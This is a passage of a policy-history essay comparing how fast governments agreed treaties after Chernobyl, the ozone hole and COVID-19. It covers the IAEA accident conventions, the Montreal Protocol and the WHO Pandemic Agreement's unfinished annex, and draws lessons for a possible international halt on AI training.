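A second dispute was over when a state must warn others. Under Article 1, a state must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. The state where the accident happens makes the initial judgment on both points. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted the duty to begin as soon as a government took emergency measures to protect its own population. Some experts replied that this went beyond the Board's mandate. Italy declined to join the consensus on scope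 and reserved its position until September.

The disputed phrase, "radiological safety significance", came from the 1985 guidelines, which had not defined it either. Switzerland pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and Canada and Portugal asked for a clearer meaning. The experts still left the phrase undefined, and the chairman listed common terminology and measurements among the most urgent tasks for later. This vagueness saved time in August 1986, but negotiators of an AI halt could not use it so easily, because developers would need to know which training runs the agreement prohibited.

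### Procedures that saved time

The IAEA gave governments a place to negotiate and staff to support them. Its Board could issue a mandate without first creating a new forum, and many governments already had representatives in Vienna. The Dutch ambassador there, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, chaired the talks. Three working groups worked on the texts in parallel. The General Conference then adopted both conventions, so governments didn't need a separate diplomatic conference.

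Each convention also needed the consent of only three states, and entered into force thirty days after the third consented. A signature counted as full consent unless the state made it subject to ratification, so governments whose constitutions allowed it could bind themselves at the signing ceremony. By 2 October, six days after the notification convention opened for signature, the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986) already gave 27 October as the date it would enter into force. Argentina had objected to allowing consent by signature, warning that a government could take on duties by saying nothing about ratification when it signed.

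The assistance convention opened for signature on the same day with the same threshold, but it took 153 days to enter into force instead of 31. Its heavier legal duties probably explain much of the difference. A state that receives help must protect foreign personnel from arrest and from legal proceedings over their work, exempt them from certain taxes and deal with claims against them. Malaysia's delegate noted that the country's own laws would normally govern such privileges. Luxembourg's delegate thought the country was very unlikely to sign, because a state that had caused an accident could charge its victims for assistance.

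A treaty can enter into force quickly while binding few states. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, including four international organisations, but some joined decades later. Kyrgyzstan consented only in September 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A warning system can start with three members because even one warning is useful to the countries that receive it, but an AI halt that small would achieve little unless it included the states where the leading developers work.

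Two other clauses made it easier for governments to commit early. The first let states apply the conventions provisionally, and several announced at the special session that they would. The IAEA told its members that it could adapt its existing structure to carry out its new functions provisionally. The second let a state opt out of the dispute procedures, under which one party could take another to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. An IAEA list of declarations shows that China used both clauses on the day the notification convention opened for signature, rejecting the dispute procedures and accepting provisional application "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety".

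The assistance convention offered further opt-outs from its rules on immunities and on claims for damage. These opt-outs shortened the bargaining because a government that disliked a clause could decline it without persuading everyone else to delete it. They work less well for a treaty's central duty, because an agreement that let states opt out of the limit on AI training would no longer be a halt.

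### What the conventions left out

Both conventions apply only "in the event of any accident", as the IAEA Bulletin (1994) points out. The notification convention requires a state to send a warning and then supply the information it has. The assistance convention requires a state to answer a request for help, but the state may decline to help. Neither convention sets standards for building or running a reactor or lets inspectors into a power plant.

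The experts also set aside the question of who should pay for damage abroad. Saudi Arabia and Morocco raised this omission at the special session (IAEA, *Record of the Seventh Plenary Meeting*, 1987). Other delegates regretted that the rules did not fully cover military accidents, and several called the conventions a first step.

These omissions kept the costs low. The American delegate welcomed the fact that neither text would by itself require more money for the IAEA. States did not have to build a verification system, so the last interval was zero. If a government concealed an accident, its neighbours might still detect the fallout with their own equipment. For instance, Poland had run a monitoring network since 1964 and used it during the Chernobyl emergency.

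The duties were light but new, and Sweden's delegate observed that no previous multilateral treaty had contained binding obligations of this type. Australia's delegate considered them less novel, arguing that the conventions built on the existing principle of international law that states must not let activities under their control damage the environment of other states. Both views help explain the speed, because governments could present the treaties as a real response to Chernobyl while accepting duties that most of them already recognised in principle.

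### The eight-year wait for a treaty on reactor safety

The accident had also raised the question of how governments should regulate reactors, but they did not agree on a treaty about this until June 1994, when a diplomatic conference adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

| Interval | Notification convention | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to mandate | 25 days | 5 years 5 months (September 1991) |
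| Mandate to agreed text | 128 days | 2 years 9 months (June 1994) |
| Agreed text to entry into force | 31 days | 2 years 4 months (October 1996) |
| Total | 184 days | About 10 years 6 months |

The most obvious explanation is the depth of the obligations, meaning how much a treaty requires states to change at home. Before Chernobyl, governments had made few binding commitments on reactor safety. The IAEA's lawyers say this was because a power plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays inside one country. A duty to warn the neighbours leaves a government free to run its reactors as it likes, while a safety treaty affects its regulators, its power companies and possibly the future of its older plants. Governments put off the harder debate over safety in 1986, which allowed them to finish the two accident conventions quickly.

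Even after the long delay, the 1994 treaty was fairly modest. Its preamble, which *Nuclear Safety* (2019) reproduces, affirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant, and calls the treaty an "incentive Convention". Parties commit to general principles instead of detailed standards. They report on their own progress and review one another's reports at regular meetings, but the treaty does not provide for international inspectors.

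A lack of preparation does not explain the difference. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA in both 1986 and 1994, said work on all three conventions went quickly because governments had already agreed on the underlying principles. In the IAEA's *Closing Comments by the Director General*, he praised "the organic growth of norms into law" and contrasted it with "instant law". The final conference on the safety convention lasted only four days. Blix was praising his own organisation's work, but the safety convention's drafters did have years of IAEA safety standards to draw on.

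Urgency is a stronger rival explanation. More than half of the ten and a half years passed before governments gave a mandate. Members of the European Community proposed a conference on nuclear safety only in 1990, when the break-up of the Soviet bloc was drawing new attention to its reactors. The drafting group then met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, whereas the 1986 experts worked for almost four weeks without a long break. Drafting took 21 months partly because the timetable was unhurried, and another accident like Chernobyl might have shortened it considerably.

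The rules on entry into force also differed. The safety convention needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had operated, and it took effect 90 days after the last of these. The requirement for reactor states partly reflects the treaty's purpose, since rules on reactor safety achieve little if the countries with reactors don't join.

It is hard to tell whether light duties or urgency made the 1986 treaties quick, because governments dealt with the lighter duties while the shock was fresh and left the heavier ones until it had faded. But they chose that order. In May 1986, when public pressure was greatest, the Board asked for treaties on warnings and assistance, not one on how to run a reactor. The 184 days are therefore a better guide to a treaty on reporting AI accidents than to an AI halt, which would restrict what developers do inside each country.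 A new shock does not necessarily make governments willing to accept heavier duties either. An attempt to strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the 2011 Fukushima accident failed.

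## The Montreal Protocol after the ozone hole: adding controls to a framework convention

Governments accepted heavier obligations in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which requires them to cut production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronic parts.

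Histories of the protocol often begin with a paper published in *Nature* on 16 May 1985, in which British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent below its 1960s level. This loss soon became known as the ozone hole. The protocol entered into force 1,326 days after the paper was published, nearly four times as long as the test ban took after the missile crisis.

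| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | Days since the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole paper | 16 May 1985 | – | 0 |
| Formal protocol talks open | 1 December 1986 | 564 | 564 |
| Adoption and opening for signature | 16 September 1987 | 289 | 853 |
| Entry into force | 1 January 1989 | 473 | 1,326 |

The table has no row for the mandate for a protocol because governments had given it 55 days before the paper appeared. On 22 March 1985 a conference in Vienna adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer. In a separate resolution, the delegates asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to continue work on a CFC protocol and authorised a conference to adopt it, "if possible in 1987" (UNEP, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act*, 1985). That conference met in Montreal in September 1987, on a timetable governments had set before anyone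 published evidence of the hole.

### Eleven years of work before the paper

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine is not used up when it reacts with ozone and can repeat the reaction about 100,000 times, according to Burgess (2015) in *Benchmarks*.

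UNEP's governing council recommended in April 1980 that countries reduce their use of the two main CFCs and stop adding production capacity. In May 1981 it set up a working group to draft a framework convention. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records that Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft to the first meeting in January 1982, and that the group met seven times in three years. The Montreal text took about six years and four months, counting from the 1981 decision.

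The group also discussed limits on CFCs, starting with an annex that the three Nordic countries proposed in 1983. By January 1985 it had two rival plans. Canada presented one on behalf of six countries, and the United States argued for it. This plan offered a choice of four options that its sponsors considered roughly equal in effect. Most of the cuts would have come from spray cans, for which cheaper substitutes already existed. The other plan, from the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union), would have capped each country's capacity to produce CFCs.

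Each side found real weaknesses in the other's plan. The American expert pointed out that the ceiling was far above current production, so irreparable damage might occur before the ceiling had any effect. The Community answered that a ban on spray cans would leave other uses free to grow. UNEP's figures supported this. Use in aerosols had fallen by 51 percent since 1976, while other uses had risen by 56 percent.

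Each side was also proposing controls that it had already adopted at home. The United States and some Nordic states had banned CFCs in most aerosols (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010), and the Community had capped its own production capacity, so neither plan would have required much change from its sponsors. The working group sent both texts to Vienna as alternatives, and the conference adopted neither. The Vienna Convention commits its parties to research, exchange of information and "appropriate measures", but it does not limit any chemical.

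The unfinished protocol still saved time. When formal talks opened in December 1986, delegates worked from its fifth revised draft, and a small group needed only three meetings to tidy up the articles on institutions, finance and signature. Like the 1962 draft of a comprehensive test ban, it was least complete where governments disagreed most. But the ozone negotiators could fill the gap with a percentage cut between a freeze and a phase-out, and they could change it later.

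### Eighteen months of preparation

Governments did not bring the talks forward after the *Nature* paper. By September 1985 they had scheduled a session for February 1987, and they kept to that date. The wait before formal talks was almost twice as long as the talks themselves.

They spent much of it on research and informal meetings. About 150 scientists completed a three-volume assessment of the ozone layer, published in early 1986. UNEP also held a two-part workshop, first on how countries produced, used and regulated CFCs and then on possible controls. The second part was in Leesburg, Virginia, on 8–12 September 1986, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986). The Foreign Service Journal recounts that Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, used the Leesburg meeting to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real. That same month the Alliance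 for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls.

The Community prepared more slowly. The decision to let the European Commission take part came on 24 November 1986, one week before the talks opened, according to EU Monitor's *COM(1986)602 EU* (1986).

### From a freeze to a cut of half

Twenty-five governments came to the first session in Geneva, although UNEP had expected 55. China and India were absent, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*. The positions below come from UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) and, for the April session, its *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

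| Participant | December 1986 | April 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A freeze near current levels, then cuts of up to 95 percent | A freeze at 1986 levels, then steps towards ending all but a few uses |
| European Community | A limit on production of two CFCs, possibly at 1986 levels, then a review | A freeze and an automatic 20 percent cut, with anything further left to reviews |
| Japan | Regulation on terms that all countries could accept | A phased approach, with a warning that strict measures would lose support |
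| Argentina and Egypt | Effective controls, with allowances or aid for developing countries | The same, with priority for equity and access to substitutes |

The Community changed its position the most in these months. In February it accepted that some reduction could be a sensible precaution if industry had time to adjust. In early April UNEP brought the main ozone modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, where they ran nine scenarios and got very similar results. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, then told delegates that they could no longer oppose controls by citing scientific disagreement. By the end of the month governments had agreed to cut production by 20 percent after an initial freeze. Negroponte (1987), a senior American official, reported in *Ozone Protection Negotiations* that they were "within reach of agreement on a protocol".

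The negotiators still disagreed about a further cut of 30 percent, which would either need a majority vote of the parties or take effect unless two thirds voted against it. The choice of voting rule mattered as much as the percentage, because under the second option countries that opposed the cut would need a two-thirds majority to block it. The final text required a total cut of 50 percent from 1986 levels by 1999.

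UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) shows that by the February session most experts had accepted 1985 or 1986 as the baseline, while the Soviet Union preferred years after the protocol's entry into force. With a past baseline, manufacturers can't raise their own limit by expanding during the negotiations. The negotiators of an AI halt would have the same reason to tie a limit to training runs already completed. But a past baseline also favours whoever was ahead at the time, and one delegate warned that a freeze at 1986 production would give existing producers a monopoly.

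The seven scheduled meetings between December and September took up only 26 of the 289 days. Delegates used much of the time between meetings to consult their governments.

### What the limits applied to

The Community wanted to limit production, while most others wanted to limit each country's net supply. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated the control article, told ADST that this caused a stalemate because European companies exported about 40 percent of their output. Under a limit on production alone, he said, they could have kept supplying Europe by exporting less, and countries that depended on imports would have gone short.

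Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise to limit both production and consumption. Both had instructions to hold firm, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected until the final session in Montreal. The *Montreal Protocol* defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and lets parties transfer production quotas to one another so that companies can close plants efficiently.

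Negotiators also had to stop countries from profiting by staying out. They agreed to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties, to list products containing them for later restrictions, and to study whether to restrict goods made with them, such as electronics. A working group had concluded in February that international trade rules probably allowed such restrictions, because they exempt measures that protect human health. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by proving that it followed the same limits. Reinstein said that the parties never had to impose them, which suggests that the threat worked, although countries may have joined for other reasons.

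Developing countries received a ten-year grace period, which would end early for any country whose use per person rose above a set level. The grace period made it easier for those that had stayed away from the talks to join later. Ghana's delegate complained in April about how few developing countries were taking part, but an Egyptian diplomat chaired the groups on trade and on developing countries, and Argentina spoke at every session. Reinstein's recollection that developing countries "basically were absent" is therefore too strong.

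The rule on entry into force became stricter during the talks. The December 1986 draft required nine ratifications. The final version required eleven, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, so a group of small users could not bring it into force alone. It also set 1 January 1989 as the earliest date, so much of the 473-day wait between adoption and entry into force was deliberate.

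The framework convention could have delayed the protocol, which could not enter into force before the convention did. By December 1986 only seven states had ratified the convention. After Montreal, the U.S. State Department told American embassies in *Cable State 319737* to press governments to join both treaties by the end of 1988. The convention took effect on 22 September 1988, three and a half years after its adoption and 101 days before the date set for the protocol. The UN registered it the same day (United Nations Treaty Series, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1988).

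Parties report their own production and trade figures. Negotiators didn't add an inspection system, which would have taken more time. Italy's delegate had counted the lack of verification measures as an advantage of the Community's plan.

### What the ozone hole contributed

Given the dates, the discovery of the ozone hole can't have been what made governments decide to negotiate, but it might have persuaded them to accept deeper cuts.

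Benedick doubted that the ozone hole played a large part in the negotiations. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. He therefore described the treaty as preventive action based on unproven theory, and insisted that the American delegation never exaggerate the science.

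The records of the talks mostly support this account. UNEP's deputy head mentioned the hole when opening the first session, and Argentina, which lies close to Antarctica, raised it in December and February. But the conclusions that the scientific working group gave delegates in April were based on computer models and did not mention Antarctica. Those models, which could not explain the hole, predicted that a true global freeze would keep ozone loss below 2 percent by 2050.

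Other accounts treat the hole as more important. Reinstein called it "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes public fear spreading through the media and says that the discovery spurred governments to act. But it also lists the American ban on CFCs in aerosols among the responses to the hole, although the ban came before the discovery. Burgess writes that regulation made little progress until 1985. This is fair, because the Vienna conference had failed to agree on controls, but Burgess also credits the Vienna resolution with making quick action possible.

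Public concern was strongest in a few countries. In February 1987 the American representative told delegates that the US public was dissatisfied with the slow pace of the talks. Benedick recalled that most other governments and peoples were unaware of the issue or indifferent, and that an Indian diplomat had called it a rich man's problem.

American industry's change of position probably mattered more to the US government. Benedick attributes the change to the growing scientific consensus, but companies had commercial reasons too. If the talks failed, the courts were likely to make the EPA impose cuts on American companies alone (National Security Archive, 2024). A treaty would bind their foreign competitors as well. DuPont, the largest producer, was working on substitutes, while its British rival ICI did not yet have any. Falkner (2005) sees business interests that favour regulation as key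 to effective environmental agreements.

The American position almost collapsed in the spring of 1987. Several members of President Reagan's cabinet, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, questioned the science and opposed going beyond a freeze and a 20 percent cut to a further 30 percent cut. In May the Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that the freeze and 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits around 100 times the costs. The further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared worthwhile.

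Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers. By 24 June, five days before talks resumed in Brussels, he had approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Benedick attributed the decision to private interventions by George Shultz, the secretary of state. The National Security Archive thinks the economists' analysis must also have played a major role, but calls what happened in those six days "something of a mystery".

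The evidence suggests that the hole neither started the process nor sped it up, though it may have helped to deepen the cuts. Between January 1985 and September 1987, the Community went from supporting a generous ceiling to accepting a cut of half. During those months, scientists also published a major assessment, their models converged, and the United States became more likely to act alone. Alarm about the hole was probably not the main cause of the Community's shift, because eighteen months after the paper it was still offering little more than a freeze.

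### A first version that could be tightened

Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, told delegates in April 1987 that they could only proceed step by step, because they could not settle in detail what should happen ten or more years later. The delegates agreed to review the limits in 1990 and every four years after that, with a scientific assessment before each review. Parties can vote to deepen the cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds them all. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which states must ratify.

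This arrangement let governments sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was. Those that wanted a phase-out could accept a 50% cut because they expected the evidence to justify more, and those that doubted the science could accept it because further cuts would depend on that evidence. The first version of the protocol already contained numbers and dates, whereas the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement left one of their hardest subjects to a later annex.

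The EPA and the State Department argued that a protocol with only a 20 percent cut would in some ways be "worse than no treaty at all", because people would believe governments had done enough. They had a point about the science, since every model run at Würzburg predicted some ozone loss even under a complete freeze.

While delegates met in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments through the ozone hole in a converted spy plane. They announced their first results about two weeks after the signing, and in March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole. The panel also found ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Earlier that month, DuPont's chairman had refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, but the company soon committed to phasing them out.

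Benedick recalled in 2001 that governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out, and over the years they expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. Proof of what caused the hole influenced these later decisions much more clearly than the hole, while still unexplained, had influenced the 1987 text.

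The first version of the protocol also made later versions less expensive to carry out, because companies that knew the market for CFCs would shrink had a reason to invest in alternatives. Four months after Montreal, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. Benedick reports that the costs turned out much lower than predicted.

A weak start was tolerable because ozone loss builds up gradually. Extra CFCs emitted while governments waited for proof would do damage for decades, but the ozone layer could still recover after a later phase-out. An AI halt could begin the same way, with a high limit on training and scheduled reviews, and governments would probably agree to that faster than to a strict limit. But developers might build the kind of system governments feared while staying within the first limit, and a stricter limit adopted afterwards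 would not undo that.

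## The WHO Pandemic Agreement after COVID-19: almost all states and no draft

The negotiators of the test ban, the accident conventions and the Montreal Protocol all had some earlier text to work from, but WHO's member states had no draft of a pandemic treaty when COVID-19 began to spread. The Pandemic Agreement they eventually wrote sets out how countries should prevent pandemics, prepare for them and share vaccines and drugs during one. On 5 December 2026, 2,501 days after WHO declared an international emergency, it was still not open for signature.

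| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | Days since the emergency was declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an international emergency | 30 January 2020 | – | 0 |
| Leaders call for a treaty | 30 March 2021 | 425 | 425 |
| Mandate | 1 December 2021 | 246 | 671 |
| Adoption, without the annex | 20 May 2025 | 1,266 | 1,937 |
| Annex still unfinished | 5 December 2026 | 564 | 2,501 |

Getting a mandate to negotiate took nearly twice as long as the entire test ban took after the missile crisis. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a treaty in November 2020. In March 2021 more than 20 heads of state and government called for one in a joint article with WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign it. In May 2021 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, decided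 only to hold a special session that November on whether to negotiate. On its last day, 1 December, that session set up a negotiating body open to all members.

The disease itself probably caused some of the delay. After Chernobyl, most governments could spare their nuclear experts for a month in Vienna, but in 2020 and 2021 health ministries were busy with the pandemic that had prompted the call for a treaty. An AI accident could occupy the relevant officials in the same way, particularly if it damaged infrastructure in many countries at once.

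### Fourteen months to a full draft

The mandate left even the legal form of the result open. In their May 2025 resolution, WHO members describe it as a mandate for a "convention, agreement or other international instrument". They did not agree until July 2022 that the text should be legally binding.

A bureau of six country representatives ran the talks. It circulated outlines during 2022 and issued the first full text, the zero draft, on 1 February 2023. That was fourteen months after the mandate, a third of the time between mandate and adoption. In 1986 the IAEA's staff had drafts of both accident conventions ready for the experts within two months.

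The bureau also had far more to cover. The adopted agreement has 35 articles, compared with five in the test ban, and their subjects include animal health, health worker training, vaccine factories and finance. Governments could trade concessions across these subjects, but a dispute over any one of them could hold up the rest.

Member states had set themselves a deadline of May 2024. The last scheduled session ended in March without agreement, as did extra sessions in April and May, and the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year.

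The negotiators reached agreement partly by weakening the text. Under the zero draft, governments would have supported temporary waivers of intellectual property rights during a pandemic, so that more factories could make vaccines without the patent holder's permission. In the adopted text, they only recognise that existing trade rules leave states some freedom to protect public health. The final version also lacks a separate article, included in an earlier draft, on monitoring how well countries had prepared.

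In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and American negotiators stopped taking part. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, report that some observers thought the American absence made other delegations more constructive. The same observers said that cuts in health funding had given the remaining governments a new reason to hurry. But the talks had lost a country that is home to several of the largest vaccine makers.

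In April 2025 the delegates met for five consecutive days, late into every night, and on the last day they worked for more than 24 hours without finishing. They still disagreed about technology transfer, the sharing of manufacturing know-how. Some governments wanted a way to compel companies to share it in a crisis, and others insisted that sharing stay voluntary. After a three-day pause, they settled the dispute in the early hours of 16 April with a footnote that defines transfer "as mutually agreed" in a way that keeps it voluntary.

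The Assembly expected to adopt the agreement without a vote, but Slovakia, whose prime minister claimed that the text violated national sovereignty, demanded one in committee on 19 May. The committee voted 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions. Iran, Italy, Poland and Russia were among those that abstained, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

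### What a country is owed for finding a virus

The agreement largely left open the issue that negotiators call pathogen access and benefit sharing. Suppose a national laboratory in a low-income country sequences a new virus from patients with unexplained pneumonia. If it posts the sequence on an open database, vaccine developers abroad can start work the same day, because they can design some vaccines from the genetic code without a physical sample. But the first doses may go to richer countries that ordered in advance, as many early doses did during COVID-19.

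Article 12 of the agreement requires manufacturers that take part in the system to reserve 20 percent of their production for WHO during a pandemic emergency, half as donations and half at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore donate 5 million and sell another 5 million to WHO at a price still to be negotiated. WHO would distribute the doses according to risk and need, especially in developing countries. The country that found the virus would have no special claim to them.

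The timing of benefits is a harder problem. The 20 percent rule applies only in a pandemic emergency, which requires, among other things, that a disease is spreading widely across several states or is at high risk of doing so. The country in the example has only a cluster of patients. If the outbreak stays within its region, the rule may never apply, even though the country has shared the virus and its people are the ones falling ill. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that governments could not accept a duty to share pathogens unless they also received benefits at these early stages. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that takes the developing countries' side, but the article also records where the two sides have converged.

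States also disagree about when a country that finds a dangerous pathogen must act. Many developed countries want it to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen and then share material on request. Other governments want to assess the risk first. They point out that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations, where the viruses pose no immediate threat to people.

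The main dispute is over when a company must sign a contract. Developing countries want companies to accept binding terms before receiving the virus or its sequence, because a country that has already handed over the sequence has little left to offer. At the 2026 Assembly, the African Group warned that leaving contracts until companies had patented products would be "procrastination", according to *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026).

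Buder describes a practical objection from the European Union and other industrialised countries. Most research never leads to a product, and contracts that apply in full from the first experiment could slow scientists down and burden small companies. Researchers might then avoid the system and get their material elsewhere.

That last risk is the basis of a more radical criticism. James Love directs Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines. His briefing note for the negotiators, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), argues that access to a virus gives countries little leverage because companies can often obtain it elsewhere. It may also be impossible to prove which sequence a company used. Love would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished product, where governments have reliable power over manufacturers. Pakistan's delegate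 gave a partial reply in November 2026, saying that finding a sequence somewhere was not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries would share faster if they could see what they got in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Love's proposal would appeal to anyone trying to finish a treaty, because it would remove the need to trace every sample and sequence. But it would also end the direct exchange of viruses for vaccines, which many developing countries believe they won in Article 12.

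### A treaty that waits for its annex

The negotiators finished the main text in 2025 by moving most of this dispute into an annex. Article 12 contains the principles and the 20 percent commitment, while the annex must define which pathogens the system covers, who may obtain them and on what terms. Governments agreed that no state could sign the agreement until the Assembly had adopted the annex.

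This condition gives developing countries some protection. Without it, other governments could have brought the duties on disease surveillance into force and postponed the benefits. It also makes the deferral very different from the one before the Montreal Protocol, when states could join the framework convention on the ozone layer before agreeing on any controls. Greenup and colleagues warn that disagreement over the annex could block the whole agreement, and the 2025 resolution has no provision for the talks failing.

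Until the agreement enters into force, states have only a voluntary arrangement. The WHO resolution urges them to act in line with the agreement's provisions if a pandemic begins before then, whereas provisional application would oblige them to.

Deferral would be more dangerous for an AI halt than for the Pandemic Agreement. If states left the limit on training to an annex and could not sign the treaty until the annex was agreed, they would have no treaty while developers carried on. If they opened the treaty for signature first, it would not require them to stop any training until the annex was agreed.

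### The talks in 2025 and 2026

The Assembly set up a working group to write the annex and gave it until May 2026. By December 2025 more than 80 states had submitted draft contracts for companies to sign. The group's sixth meeting, in March 2026, ended without a text. WHO (2026) reported that the open issues included how to define and distribute benefits, what form the contracts should take and how to govern the system. Another week of talks ended on 1 May without an agreement.

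Later that month the Assembly gave the group another year. The group could submit the annex in May 2027 or at a special session in 2026, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). Brazil and Botswana wanted to finish within 2026, but many other states warned against rushing. The Assembly also told the group to develop legally binding contracts between WHO and the companies. Buder notes that this makes it harder for governments to fall back on voluntary promises.

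In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), sent from Geneva and Brasília, appealed to world leaders to help finish the annex. When negotiators met again in July, they had two complete models to compare.

| Question | African Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where do samples and data stay? | With the country or region that provides them | In existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
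| How does a company get access? | It accepts an access agreement and signs a benefit-sharing contract with WHO | By one of several routes with different conditions |
| What does the model favour? | State control and early legal obligations | Flexibility and wide participation |

The group did not choose between the two models, which overlap despite the argument over them. Both include a network of laboratories that WHO would coordinate, binding contracts, and a permanent identifier that would let others trace each sample's origin.

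In September the negotiators were still defining a "pathogen with pandemic potential". They came to accept that the system should use both a list of known pathogens and a risk assessment for new ones, but then disagreed over whether the definition should read "including" or "comprised of" these two categories. "Including" would legally leave room for pathogens outside both categories, and many developing countries wanted a fixed scope. Some delegations told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Later that month the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration calling for the talks to conclude.

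The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who had co-chaired the final stage of the main negotiations, returned as co-chair. Tedros told delegates that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", only a working one that they could strengthen later. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported that the round ended without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, announced considerable progress on both access and benefits. The negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March, so the option of a special session in 2026 has in effect lapsed.

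The optimism is hard to judge because the chairs and WHO's leadership have an interest in sounding hopeful. Tedros had already spoken of "real progress" in May, when WHO (2026) announced that the talks needed more time. The May 2027 Assembly will also elect Tedros's successor, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, expects the campaign to affect the negotiations.

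Even if states adopt the annex in May 2027, the agreement will not enter into force until 60 of them ratify it. The tobacco convention of 2003, the only earlier treaty adopted under the same article of the WHO constitution, needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months to enter into force. If the Pandemic Agreement also took 21 months, it would enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the emergency began.

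### The same governments, with an existing text

While they negotiated the agreement, WHO's members were amending the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks, which were last fully revised in 2005. The two negotiations followed the same pandemic, involved nearly the same states and had the same deadline of May 2024. The working group on the Regulations finished almost exactly on time, and the Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June.

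| Interval | Amendments to the Regulations | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to mandate | 2 years 4 months (May 2022) | 1 year 10 months (December 2021) |
| Mandate to agreed text | 2 years (June 2024) | 3 years 6 months (May 2025), without the annex |
| Agreed text to entry into force | 1 year 4 months (September 2025) | Not yet open for signature |
| Total | 5 years 8 months | More than 6 years 10 months so far |

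The existing text helped in two ways. Governments could propose changes to particular articles without first agreeing on what the document should contain, and they submitted more than 300. The 2024 amendments also did not need ratification, because changes to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them within a fixed period. They took effect on 19 September 2025 for most parties, and a year later for four countries that had rejected an earlier change shortening the waiting period. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments.

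But the amendments were also less demanding than the Pandemic Agreement. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", whose definition the Agreement borrows. They also set up a committee to promote implementation and a financial mechanism, which Greenup and colleagues describe as a way to mobilise money for countries rather than a fund. The most divisive subject, the terms for exchanging viruses for vaccines, remained in the other negotiation. The comparison therefore cannot show how much it helped to start from an existing text and how much it helped to leave that subject out. Even so, almost six years passed between the shock and binding rules.

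### Why the agreement took so long

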